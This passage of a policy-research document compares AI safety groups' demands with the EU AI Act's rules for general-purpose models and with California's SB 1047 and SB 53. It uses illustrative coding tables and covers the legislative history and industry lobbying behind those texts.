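A language model can answer a plainly worded question about a letter, so what it treats as a position depends on the question. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) asked a model which topics people raised in 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The model had to support every topic with an exact quotation, and they found 99.1% of these quotations in the original submissions.

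The same requirement would suit a coding sheet for AI laws, because a reader can check a quotation in seconds. But finding a quotation in the source doesn't prove that it supports the code. The model also extracted topics rather than positions, so a company that welcomed a ban on manipulative design and one that opposed it could both appear under that topic. The model could add topics that the Commission had not listed, such as age verification, which would help a coder who doesn't want to take a list of issues entirely from the law.

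Asking a model directly about positions or concerns introduces another difficulty. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 responses to the Commission's consultation on AI regulation that contained both free text and answers to survey questions. A language model read the text and scored each respondent's concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI from 0 to 5. The scores were almost the same across five runs, with a reliability above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

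The model's scores hardly matched the respondents' own survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's rights score correlated almost as strongly with survey answers on explainability as with those on rights, so it may have measured how much a respondent emphasised problems with AI in general.

Part of the mismatch arises because the model judged whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was about them. An organisation can be very worried about safety and write its letter about something else. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina recognise this, and add that the survey isn't a perfect measure of concern either. They tested only one model, and a different model or a better question might have produced better results.

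The mismatch differed between types of organisation. Relative to other respondents, business associations emphasised concerns about AI more in their texts than in their survey answers, while public authorities did the reverse. If a coder compared AI safety groups with industry using letters for one and survey answers for the other, part of the difference could come from the type of document. The finding doesn't rule out coding letters, since preference attainment concerns what groups said they wanted, but it is another reason to doubt that a stated position is an ideal point.

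The study also shows that running a model repeatedly can't replace a human check, because five runs of one model are like one coder giving the same answer five times. A better test would have two people code a sample of the demands blind, and measure the model's kappa against their agreed answers separately for the issue, the position and the match with the law. The EPA study suggests that a model could pass on the issue and fail on the other two.

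### What researchers have published

No published study appears to have scored AI safety groups' demands, issue by issue, against the AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although a thesis or working paper could be easy to miss.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score AI laws on how strongly the text emphasises five goals, including safety and security. Testing and evaluation count for 25% of the safety and security score, and whistleblower protections for 10%. The experts they interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. Their tool doesn't compare a law with anyone's demands, so a bill could score highly on safety even if legislators had rejected every amendment that safety groups proposed.

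The table lists the closest published work.

| Work | Source of positions | Compared with | Smallest unit in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallberg and colleagues | Survey answers from 505 organisations | No legal text | Broad categories, such as business and NGOs |
| Loehr | Consultation responses | The AI Act at the proposal stage | Coalitions of interest groups |
| Lake | 326 position papers | The White Paper and the final AI Act | Six clusters of organisations |
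| Batzdorfer and Santagiustina | 348 consultation texts | The same respondents' survey answers | Types of organisation |
| Carvão and colleagues | None | Weighted lists of policy goals | Individual laws and proposals |

None of these works reports a separate result for AI safety groups, and the consultation studies use responses from before SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act existed. A study of such groups covering three groups, ten issues and four texts would require at most 120 codes, few enough for two people to assign by hand, perhaps using a language model to find the relevant passages.

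## The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models

Legislators rewrote the rules for general-purpose models several times between the European Commission's 2021 proposal and the final AI Act. Weeks before the final deal, three governments tried to replace the main duties with self-regulation. The same final text can therefore count as a gain or a loss for a safety group, depending on which earlier text the coder compares it with.

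### From the proposal to the deal

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use, such as screening job applicants. A system with hundreds of possible uses didn't fit this scheme. In late 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, added a draft article on general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to that article in a May 2022 paper and acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of the paper's main recommendation.

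The Czech government, which chaired the Council later in 2022, went further. BSA, a software industry association, objected that the Czech draft would make all general-purpose AI meet most of the Act's requirements before going on the market, regardless of risk. The Council adopted a softer position in December 2022. It applied some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones but left the Commission to work out the details. It also exempted developers who "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions of use" and had no good reason to expect misuse.

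The Parliament was still working on its position when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The Parliament dropped that idea and in June adopted Article 28b, which covered foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, and other companies can adapt them to many tasks. The article would have required their developers to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

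By October 2023, negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission were discussing two levels of duties, the stricter one for "very capable" foundation models. The talks then nearly collapsed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) dates the setback to 9 November, when some participants in a Council working group opposed any rules for foundation models. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper setting out an alternative, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

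Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, and the EU could introduce them only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the problem. The paper also opposed two levels of duties.

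A Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Voss also rejected the paper, though he had been sceptical of the stricter proposal in March. The Commission then offered a compromise that avoided the term "foundation models" and put duties on the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" (Fortune, 2023). Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, and the final Act uses the Commission's term.

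### What Articles 51 to 56 require

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build the models into their own products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

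Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and it can change the threshold. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite the amount of computation.

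The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) places extra duties on developers of these models. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Systemic risks arise from a model's high-impact capabilities and could affect, for example, public health, public security or society as a whole.

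Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which spell out how to meet these duties. A developer can follow an approved code or show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (text of the Act as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission enforces the duties and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to impose fines began only in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

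### What the groups asked for

FLI's May 2022 paper is the best source for its position because it is early and contains draft articles. FLI wanted the original developer of a general-purpose system to count as its provider, the party with the main legal duties. Developers would have to assess foreseeable misuse and check regularly for new risks. Before release, the system would also have to be assessed with the help of a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products.

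On other issues a coder has to use FLI's July 2023 paper, *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk 2023), despite its late date. It recommends that the rules cover open-source systems and not divide general-purpose AI into classes with different duties. It also recommends that systems log events automatically, that companies using the systems tell developers about risks, and that an independent EU body oversee the rules.

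The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed three classes in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (September 2023): cutting-edge general-purpose models, other general-purpose models, and generative AI systems built on them. It estimated that about 10 companies would be in the first class, 14 in the second and more than 400 in the third, with some companies in more than one. The classes would depend on how general a model's capabilities were, and regulators would use training computation as an approximate measure until they had a better one.

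The Future Society pointed out that developers already know how much computation they use, and can predict it, because it is a major part of their costs. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google replied in effect that computation is the wrong thing to measure. It argued that two models could take the same amount of computation to train even if only one of the developers tested carefully for safety. Better training methods can also produce a capable model with less computation. Google preferred to test what models can do, as crash tests do for cars, but conceded that suitable tests were not yet well established.

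Google was right that computation is a poor measure of risk, but legislators needed something they could apply immediately. The Act's legal test is a model's capabilities, and a model is presumed to meet that test if its training used enough computation. This gives both sides part of what they wanted.

The industry body used for comparison is DIGITALEUROPE, a European trade association for digital industries. In October, in *AI Act trilogues* (2023), it asked for a light-touch approach focused on sharing information between companies. It also wanted an open-source exemption, centralised governance and a 48-month transition period. In November, it and national trade associations published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency standards and said that the concept of "high-impact" models "cannot be measured".

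### Scores on eight issues

The table applies the coding sheet to FLI's demands and the 2024 Act. The codes are illustrative.

| Issue | FLI's demand | Clause | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Cover general-purpose AI "by default" (2022) | Article 53 | 0.5 | The chapter covers models and leaves some outside its scope |
| Developers' duties | Treat the original developer as a provider (2022) | Articles 53 and 55 | 1 | Developers have duties of their own, whatever their customers do |
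| Compute threshold | Same duties for all general-purpose systems (2023) | Article 51 | 0 | The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk |
| Risk assessment | Make every developer assess misuse and new risks (2022) | Article 55(1)(b) | 0.5 | Only developers of models with systemic risk must do this |
| Outside evaluation | Involve an independent body before release (2022) | Article 55(1)(a) | 0 | Developers must evaluate their models but can do it themselves |
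| Incident reporting | Automatic logs, and reports from users to developers (2023) | Article 55(1)(c) | 0.5 | Some developers must track serious incidents, but the chapter doesn't make users report to them |
| Open source | Same duties for open-source systems (2023) | Article 53(2) | 0.5 | Free open-source models are exempt from some duties unless they have systemic risk |
| Enforcement | An independent EU body (2023) | Articles 88 and 101 | 0.5 | The Commission enforces centrally, but its AI Office is not independent of it |

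FLI scores 3.5 out of 8, or 0.44. On the four issues its 2022 paper covers, it scores 2 out of 4, or 0.50.

The 0 for outside evaluation is the most important result, because an independent check before release was one of FLI's most consistent demands. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so a developer can comply without hiring an outside evaluator. The Commission can investigate a model by evaluating it or appointing independent experts to do so, but the Act does not require this before release.

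The 0 for the compute threshold is more debatable. Brakel and Uuk objected mainly to separating foundation models from other general-purpose systems. They feared that companies would avoid the stricter duties by stopping European firms from building on their systems. A threshold based on computation wouldn't create that incentive, so a coder could reasonably decide that FLI took no position on it. FLI's average would then rise to 0.50. Leaving the issue blank would also reduce double counting, since the threshold already lowers FLI's code for risk assessment.

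The eight issues leave out two specific demands that FLI made in July 2023. FLI had drafted a requirement for customer checks, which the chapter doesn't include. FLI also wanted legislators to delete the Council's exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, and the chapter doesn't contain that exemption. Scoring these demands 0 and 1 would bring FLI's average to 0.45, so leaving them out makes little difference.

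The next table gives the codes for the other two organisations. The Future Society's codes are based on its published list of main findings, where it takes a clear position on the first three issues.

| Issue | The Future Society | DIGITALEUROPE | Reason for DIGITALEUROPE's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 1 | 0 | It wanted the Act to regulate high-risk uses, not specific technologies |
| Developers' duties | 1 | 0.5 | Most developers' duties are mainly about information, but some have much heavier ones |
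| Compute threshold | 1 | 0 | It opposed a separate class for high-impact models |
| Risk assessment | Blank | 0.5 | Most developers are exempt |
| Outside evaluation | Blank | 1 | No developer has to hire an outside evaluator |
| Incident reporting | Blank | 0.5 | Most developers are exempt |
| Open source | Blank | 0.5 | The exemption is only partial |
| Enforcement | Blank | 0.5 | Enforcement is centralised, but the transition took 12 months, not 48 |

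The Future Society's average of 1 covers only three fairly broad issues, so it doesn't show that the group was more successful than FLI. The contrast on the compute threshold is more informative, because the same article is a success for one group and a failure for the other. A single score for "AI safety groups" would hide their disagreement.

DIGITALEUROPE also gets 3.5 out of 8, the same as FLI, partly because both often get a code of 0.5. When the law puts a duty on only some developers, a group that wanted it for everyone and a group that wanted it for no one both get 0.5. DIGITALEUROPE's codes for risk assessment, outside evaluation and incident reporting depend on an inference from its general request to limit the rules to transparency. Without those three codes, its average falls to 0.30.

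### The 2021 and November 2023 baselines

The next table scores FLI's demands against the 2021 proposal and the three governments' paper, as if each had become law. The 2021 proposal scores the same as the reversion point because neither it nor existing EU law had rules written for these models.

| Issue | 2021 proposal | November 2023 paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
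| Developers' duties | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compute threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outside evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Open source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |

The November paper gets no code above 0.5 because its only mandatory requirement was the model card, which carried no sanctions at first. It gets 0.5 on the compute threshold because the governments wanted to treat every foundation model the same way, which was closer to FLI's stated position than the final Act is. It gets 0 for enforcement because the governments wrote only that a governance body "could" check the cards.

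FLI therefore gains 3.5 points measured against the 2021 proposal but only 1.5 against the November paper. This may surprise anyone who followed the dispute, because the Act looks like a larger success next to the paper. In November 2023 the EU's three biggest countries were trying to remove binding duties that negotiators had been discussing for months, and three weeks later those duties were in the deal. The change since 2021 seems less dramatic because leaving out general-purpose AI became harder to defend as the technology spread, and adding a chapter can seem almost inevitable in hindsight.

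The two comparisons also cover very different lengths of time. The text gained 3.5 points in the more than two and a half years after the Commission's proposal, and 1.5 points in the three weeks after the governments' paper. Scores measure how far the text moved, not how dramatic or difficult the change was, so a fast gain doesn't count for more even if it seems more impressive. The gain from the governments' paper is smaller because they had already accepted some transparency duties that the Commission's proposal didn't contain.

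A coder could argue that self-regulation without sanctions isn't law and give the November paper 0 on every issue. The gain would then be 3.5 from either baseline. Whatever weights the coder gives the issues, the gain from the November paper can't be larger than the gain from the 2021 proposal, because FLI's code for the proposal is already 0 on every issue.

The same Act would look like a small defeat for FLI if compared with the Parliament's position of June 2023. The Parliament included open-source foundation models and wanted an independent AI Office, so its position would score 1 instead of 0.5 on those two issues. It would score 0 on incident reporting, and the other codes would stay the same. The total would be 4, so FLI lost half a point between June and December.

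DIGITALEUROPE's loss is largest when the 2021 proposal is used as the baseline. Because the proposal put no special duties on general-purpose models, it gave the association what it wanted on every issue except enforcement. DIGITALEUROPE fell from 7 points on the proposal to 3.5 on the final Act, while FLI rose from 0 to the same score.

### The Code of Practice and the Omnibus

Coders must also decide whether to count codes of practice as part of the final text, because the chapter leaves many details to these codes. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Its safety and security part covers models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

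If the Code counts as part of the outcome, FLI's score for outside evaluation rises from 0 to 0.5, and its average on the eight issues rises to 0.50. A 1 would be too high because FLI wanted an officially authorised body to be involved in every assessment and developers to obtain certification before release, and the Code requires neither. The Code's exceptions also bring it closer to Google's position, which opposed compulsory external testing "regardless of identified risk".

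It is better to keep the 0 in the main score and report the 0.5 for the Code separately, because the coding sheet counts only what the law requires. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. The argument for counting it is that it is the obvious way for a large developer to show that it complies with Article 55. Developers can rely on a code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, under the provision reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

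None of the other scores changes. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. This makes the developer's duty more precise, but it doesn't add the reporting from users to developers that FLI asked for.

The Code also gave Google something it had asked for. In October 2023 the company urged the Commission to work with industry and AI experts on a code of practice for the most advanced models. But Google wanted the code to accompany rules for high-risk uses, and the Act instead ties it to binding rules for the models themselves.

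The Digital Omnibus was mainly about other chapters. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged, but it proposed removing the Commission's power under Article 56 to make a code of practice binding across the EU. Under that wording, none of the eight scoring codes would change, but the EU would lose one way of making outside evaluation compulsory later. Anyone scoring the amended Act would need to check the adopted version of Article 56.

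### Industry lobbying on the chapter

The fullest account of company lobbying is *Byte by byte*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. It draws on meeting registers and on documents obtained through freedom of information requests. The group counted 277 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, up to early October. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. Senior Commission officials had 97 meetings, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

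These figures measure only access, so the documents are more useful. Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the Parliament's text. Meta sent them a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, in the format the negotiators used. Few civil society groups could match that amount of work.

The campaign group's report includes no replies from the companies to its findings, but Google's paper explains why the company opposed compulsory outside testing. Google said there were no settled standards for such tests and too few qualified people to run them, and that publishing weaknesses could put Europeans at risk. It also worried that testers who worked for several competitors would learn their secrets. The concerns about standards and staff were reasonable in 2023, but they are a better argument for phasing in a requirement than for having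 none.

Other trade associations made similar arguments. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), six of them objected that the criteria for "high impact" models had no clear link to risk. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, led 15 associations that wanted rules only for high-risk applications.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the requirements it considered necessary. It published this before the December 2023 deal, which put binding duties on model providers despite the industry's objections. The conclusion is more convincing on outside evaluation, because in October 2023 negotiators were considering regular checks by independent auditors for the most capable models, and the final Act doesn't require them.

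Microsoft's record also shows why the date of a demand matters as much for companies as for safety groups. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft proposed that the Act cover only the most capable foundation models. The final Act reserves its heaviest duties for such models, so Microsoft appears to have partly succeeded. But the campaign group argues from internal emails that the company already knew negotiators were discussing separate levels of duties, four days before the press reported it. If so, Microsoft may have chosen its demand to match the likely result, and a coder should use its September paper instead.

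## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the three organisations that sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish the precautions they take. A coder who scores only enacted laws would find that the sponsors went from nothing in 2024 to a modest gain in 2025, but one who compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed would find that they lost more than half of what that version would have given them.

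### The sponsors

SB 1047's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. All of these sponsors except Economic Security California Action are AI safety groups. Encode is the only safety group that sponsored both bills, so it is the only one whose results as a sponsor can be tracked over time.

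The bills don't show which sponsor asked for which clause, so the scores below describe the sponsors as a team. Both bills include a plan for a public computing cluster, which looks more like a priority for an economic-policy organisation than for a group worried about catastrophes. Leaving that plan out of the scoring would change the scores for the passed SB 1047 and the signed SB 53 by less than 0.05.

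Lists of supporters are even less precise. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice as separate supporters, though they appear to be one organisation.

### SB 1047 from March 2024 to the veto

The table gives illustrative codes for SB 1047 at three stages: the version of 20 March 2024, about six weeks after Wiener introduced the bill; the text that both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024); and the law after the veto. The demand on each row is the strongest wording in either version of the bill, which assumes that the sponsors wanted as much as their bill ever contained.

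| Issue | Demand | March version | As passed | After the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | Every covered developer publishes its plan for preventing catastrophes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shutdown capability | Every covered developer can promptly shut down its models | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside audits | An independent auditor checks compliance every year | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enforcement before harm | The state can fine unsafe conduct before it hurts anyone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
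| State oversight body | A new body sets standards and reviews developers' certifications | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors can safely report violations and severe risks | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Public computing | The state creates a public computing cluster | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total out of 7 | | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Under the March version of SB 1047, a developer could avoid many of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. Only developers that couldn't do this needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. They had to give the protocol to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, but the committee's summary lists no duty to publish it. The agency would also accredit outside experts to certify developers' practices, but developers didn't have to hire them.

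The passed bill applied these duties to every developer of a covered model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered expensive modified versions of such models. Developers had to publish their protocols, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill also gave whistleblower protection to contractors and unpaid advisers, and let staff report a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law.

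The sponsors lost ground on the other three rows. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the Frontier Model Division. The board would approve the state's rules on audits and on which models the bill covered, but it wouldn't review developers' certifications. The public computing cluster shrank to a consortium that would design one if the legislature provided the money.

Enforcement before harm is the hardest row to code. In the March version, the attorney general could seek court orders only after harm or when danger was imminent, but the committee's summary includes no such condition on fines. The passed bill tied most fines to harm or imminent danger but let the attorney general ask a court to stop any violation. The March version gets the higher code because the demand is about fines. A coder who considered court orders equally important would give both versions 0.5, lowering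 the March total to 4.

The rise from 4.5 to 5.5 overstates the improvement, because the seven issues leave out a large loss. The March version of the bill barred a developer from beginning to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use it to cause a catastrophe. The passed bill banned only the release of such a model. Adding this issue, with a 1 for March and a 0 for August, would bring both totals to 5.5 out of 8.

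All the codes fall to 0 after the veto. Whistleblower protection comes closest to an exception, because California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. But without SB 1047, a company could legally release a powerful model with no safety protocol, so an employee would have no illegal conduct to report.

### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

Anthropic isn't an AI safety group under the definition used here, but its requests are still useful because it itemised them shortly before the final amendments. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to dictate methods, and that companies should instead publish protocols of their own design and share liability if a weak protocol contributed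 to a catastrophe.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only two amended versions after this letter, dated 19 and 22 August. If the passed bill lacks a provision that Anthropic asked legislators to remove in July, they must therefore have removed it in August. The table covers Anthropic's six main requests and two of its minor ones.

| Request | Result in the passed bill | Effect on the sponsors' score |
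|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or dishonest protocols and imminent danger | Partly met | −0.5 |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Met | Not scored |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly met, because the new board and an existing agency took over some of its powers | −0.5 |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Met | Not scored |
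| Remove the duty on computing suppliers to check their customers | Not met | Not scored |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Not met | 0 |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state (minor) | Met | +0.5 |
| Extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days (minor) | Not met | Not scored |

If the other rows stayed the same in August, the sponsors' score fell from 6 to 5.5 out of 7. The cuts to enforcement and oversight lowered it by a point, but it regained half a point because Anthropic also wanted companies to publish their protocols. The net loss would be larger if the sponsors cared more about enforcement than about publication.

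Anthropic got two of its six main requests in full and two in part, so it scores 0.5. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill appeared to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It is reassuring that the score matches the company's own judgement, though the match depends on weighting every request equally. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

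The amendments changed Anthropic's position but not that of several other critics. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill, objecting to its liability provisions, customer checks and shutdown requirements. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

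### How to score a vetoed bill

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted".

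Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 is a poor guide to SB 53, the law he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. A start-up with little revenue that spent $200 million training a model could therefore have had more duties under SB 1047 than under SB 53. SB 53 is closer to his call for rules based on evidence, because it followed an expert report. The biggest change was in what developers have to do, and Newsom wrote much less about that in his message than about which models the law should cover.

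The argument for scoring the sponsors on the bill that passed is that a legislature's vote is itself a political outcome. Majorities in both houses accepted annual audits, a shutdown capability and a new state board. Scoring SB 1047 at 0 would rank it with a proposal that no legislator was willing to introduce. The passed bill's score of 5.5 out of 7, or 0.79, is a much better measure of how far the sponsors got with the legislature.

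One reason to score the law in force is that SB 1047 was vetoed, so no developer had to do anything differently. This rule also treats SB 1047 like the other texts, which are scored on what they require. Votes for a bill may overstate support for it when legislators expect a veto, because they can please the bill's supporters without having to answer for its results.

SB 1047 gets no credit for SB 53, because SB 53 has its own score and the same clauses would be counted twice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report that Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. Whether SB 1047 caused any part of SB 53 is a separate question about influence.

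It is best to report both figures, with 0 as the main score because the veto left the law unchanged, and 0.79 labelled as the result in the legislature.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The table compares the group's advice, as the Assembly committee presents it, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

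| Subject | Advice in the report | What SB 53 does | Does SB 53 follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers should disclose their models' risks and how they reduce them | Large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Yes |
| Incidents | Combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users | Developers must report serious incidents, and members of the public may | Yes |
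| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report risky conduct that breaks no law | Protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on such risks | Partly |
| Thresholds | Make both the numbers and the measures easy to update, and be wary of thresholds based on company size | A state department recommends updates to the legislature, and the main duties depend on revenue | Mostly not |
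| Outside evaluation | Have independent experts evaluate safety protocols | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators but don't have to use any | Partly |

Davis Wright Tremaine says SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. That is fair for the rows on transparency and incidents, but the law departs from the report on thresholds and is weaker on outside evaluation.

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both drew on the report. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations argued against the bill by quoting the report's warning about company-size thresholds, pointing out that a small developer such as China's DeepSeek could build a powerful model. A clause that follows the report may be a success for a safety group, for its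 opponents or for both, so the coder still has to compare the clause with what each side asked for.

### SB 53 against no law and against SB 1047

SB 53 as introduced scores 0 on published safety protocols because later Assembly amendments added that duty, as the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* shows. The next table therefore starts with the version the Assembly privacy committee approved 10–0, before legislators narrowed it. The codes for that version are based on the committee's later list of changes. That list includes no change that would affect the codes for shutdown, oversight or public computing, so all three are assumed to have stayed the same.

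The table also adds incident reporting. The demand is that developers tell the state about dangerous incidents even if nobody has been hurt.

| Issue | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 at the committee's first vote | SB 53 as signed | Signed law compared with no law | Signed law compared with SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shutdown capability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
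| Outside audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Enforcement before harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| State oversight body | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Public computing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total out of 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 3 | +3 | −3.5 |

SB 53 is a gain compared with no law because California previously had none of these requirements. Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The +3 score may overstate the practical change for the largest companies. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. But a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time, whereas it now risks a fine if it stops publishing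 its framework or fails to follow it.

SB 53, the signed law, is weaker than SB 1047 on five issues, equal on three and stronger on none. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models or to hire an auditor, as SB 1047 would have. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. They also have 15 days to report most incidents, instead of 72 hours, but must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

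The duties can differ even where the codes are equal. SB 1047 required the safety protocol to set out precautions that would meet a duty of reasonable care. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects and to follow its own framework, but doesn't say how strict the framework must be. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company ignores its framework, but not if it follows a weak one.

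SB 53's fines are also much smaller. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm or imminent danger was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Both bills still have an enforcement code of 0.5, because SB 53 allows fines for unpublished documents and broken promises before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 1047 mostly relied on court orders at that stage.

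The list of issues slightly favours SB 1047 because most of it comes from that bill. SB 53 added a public report on each new model and regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. If a coder added the public report as a ninth issue and scored it 1 for SB 53 and 0 for SB 1047, SB 1047's lead would narrow from 3.5 points to 2.5 but would still be large.

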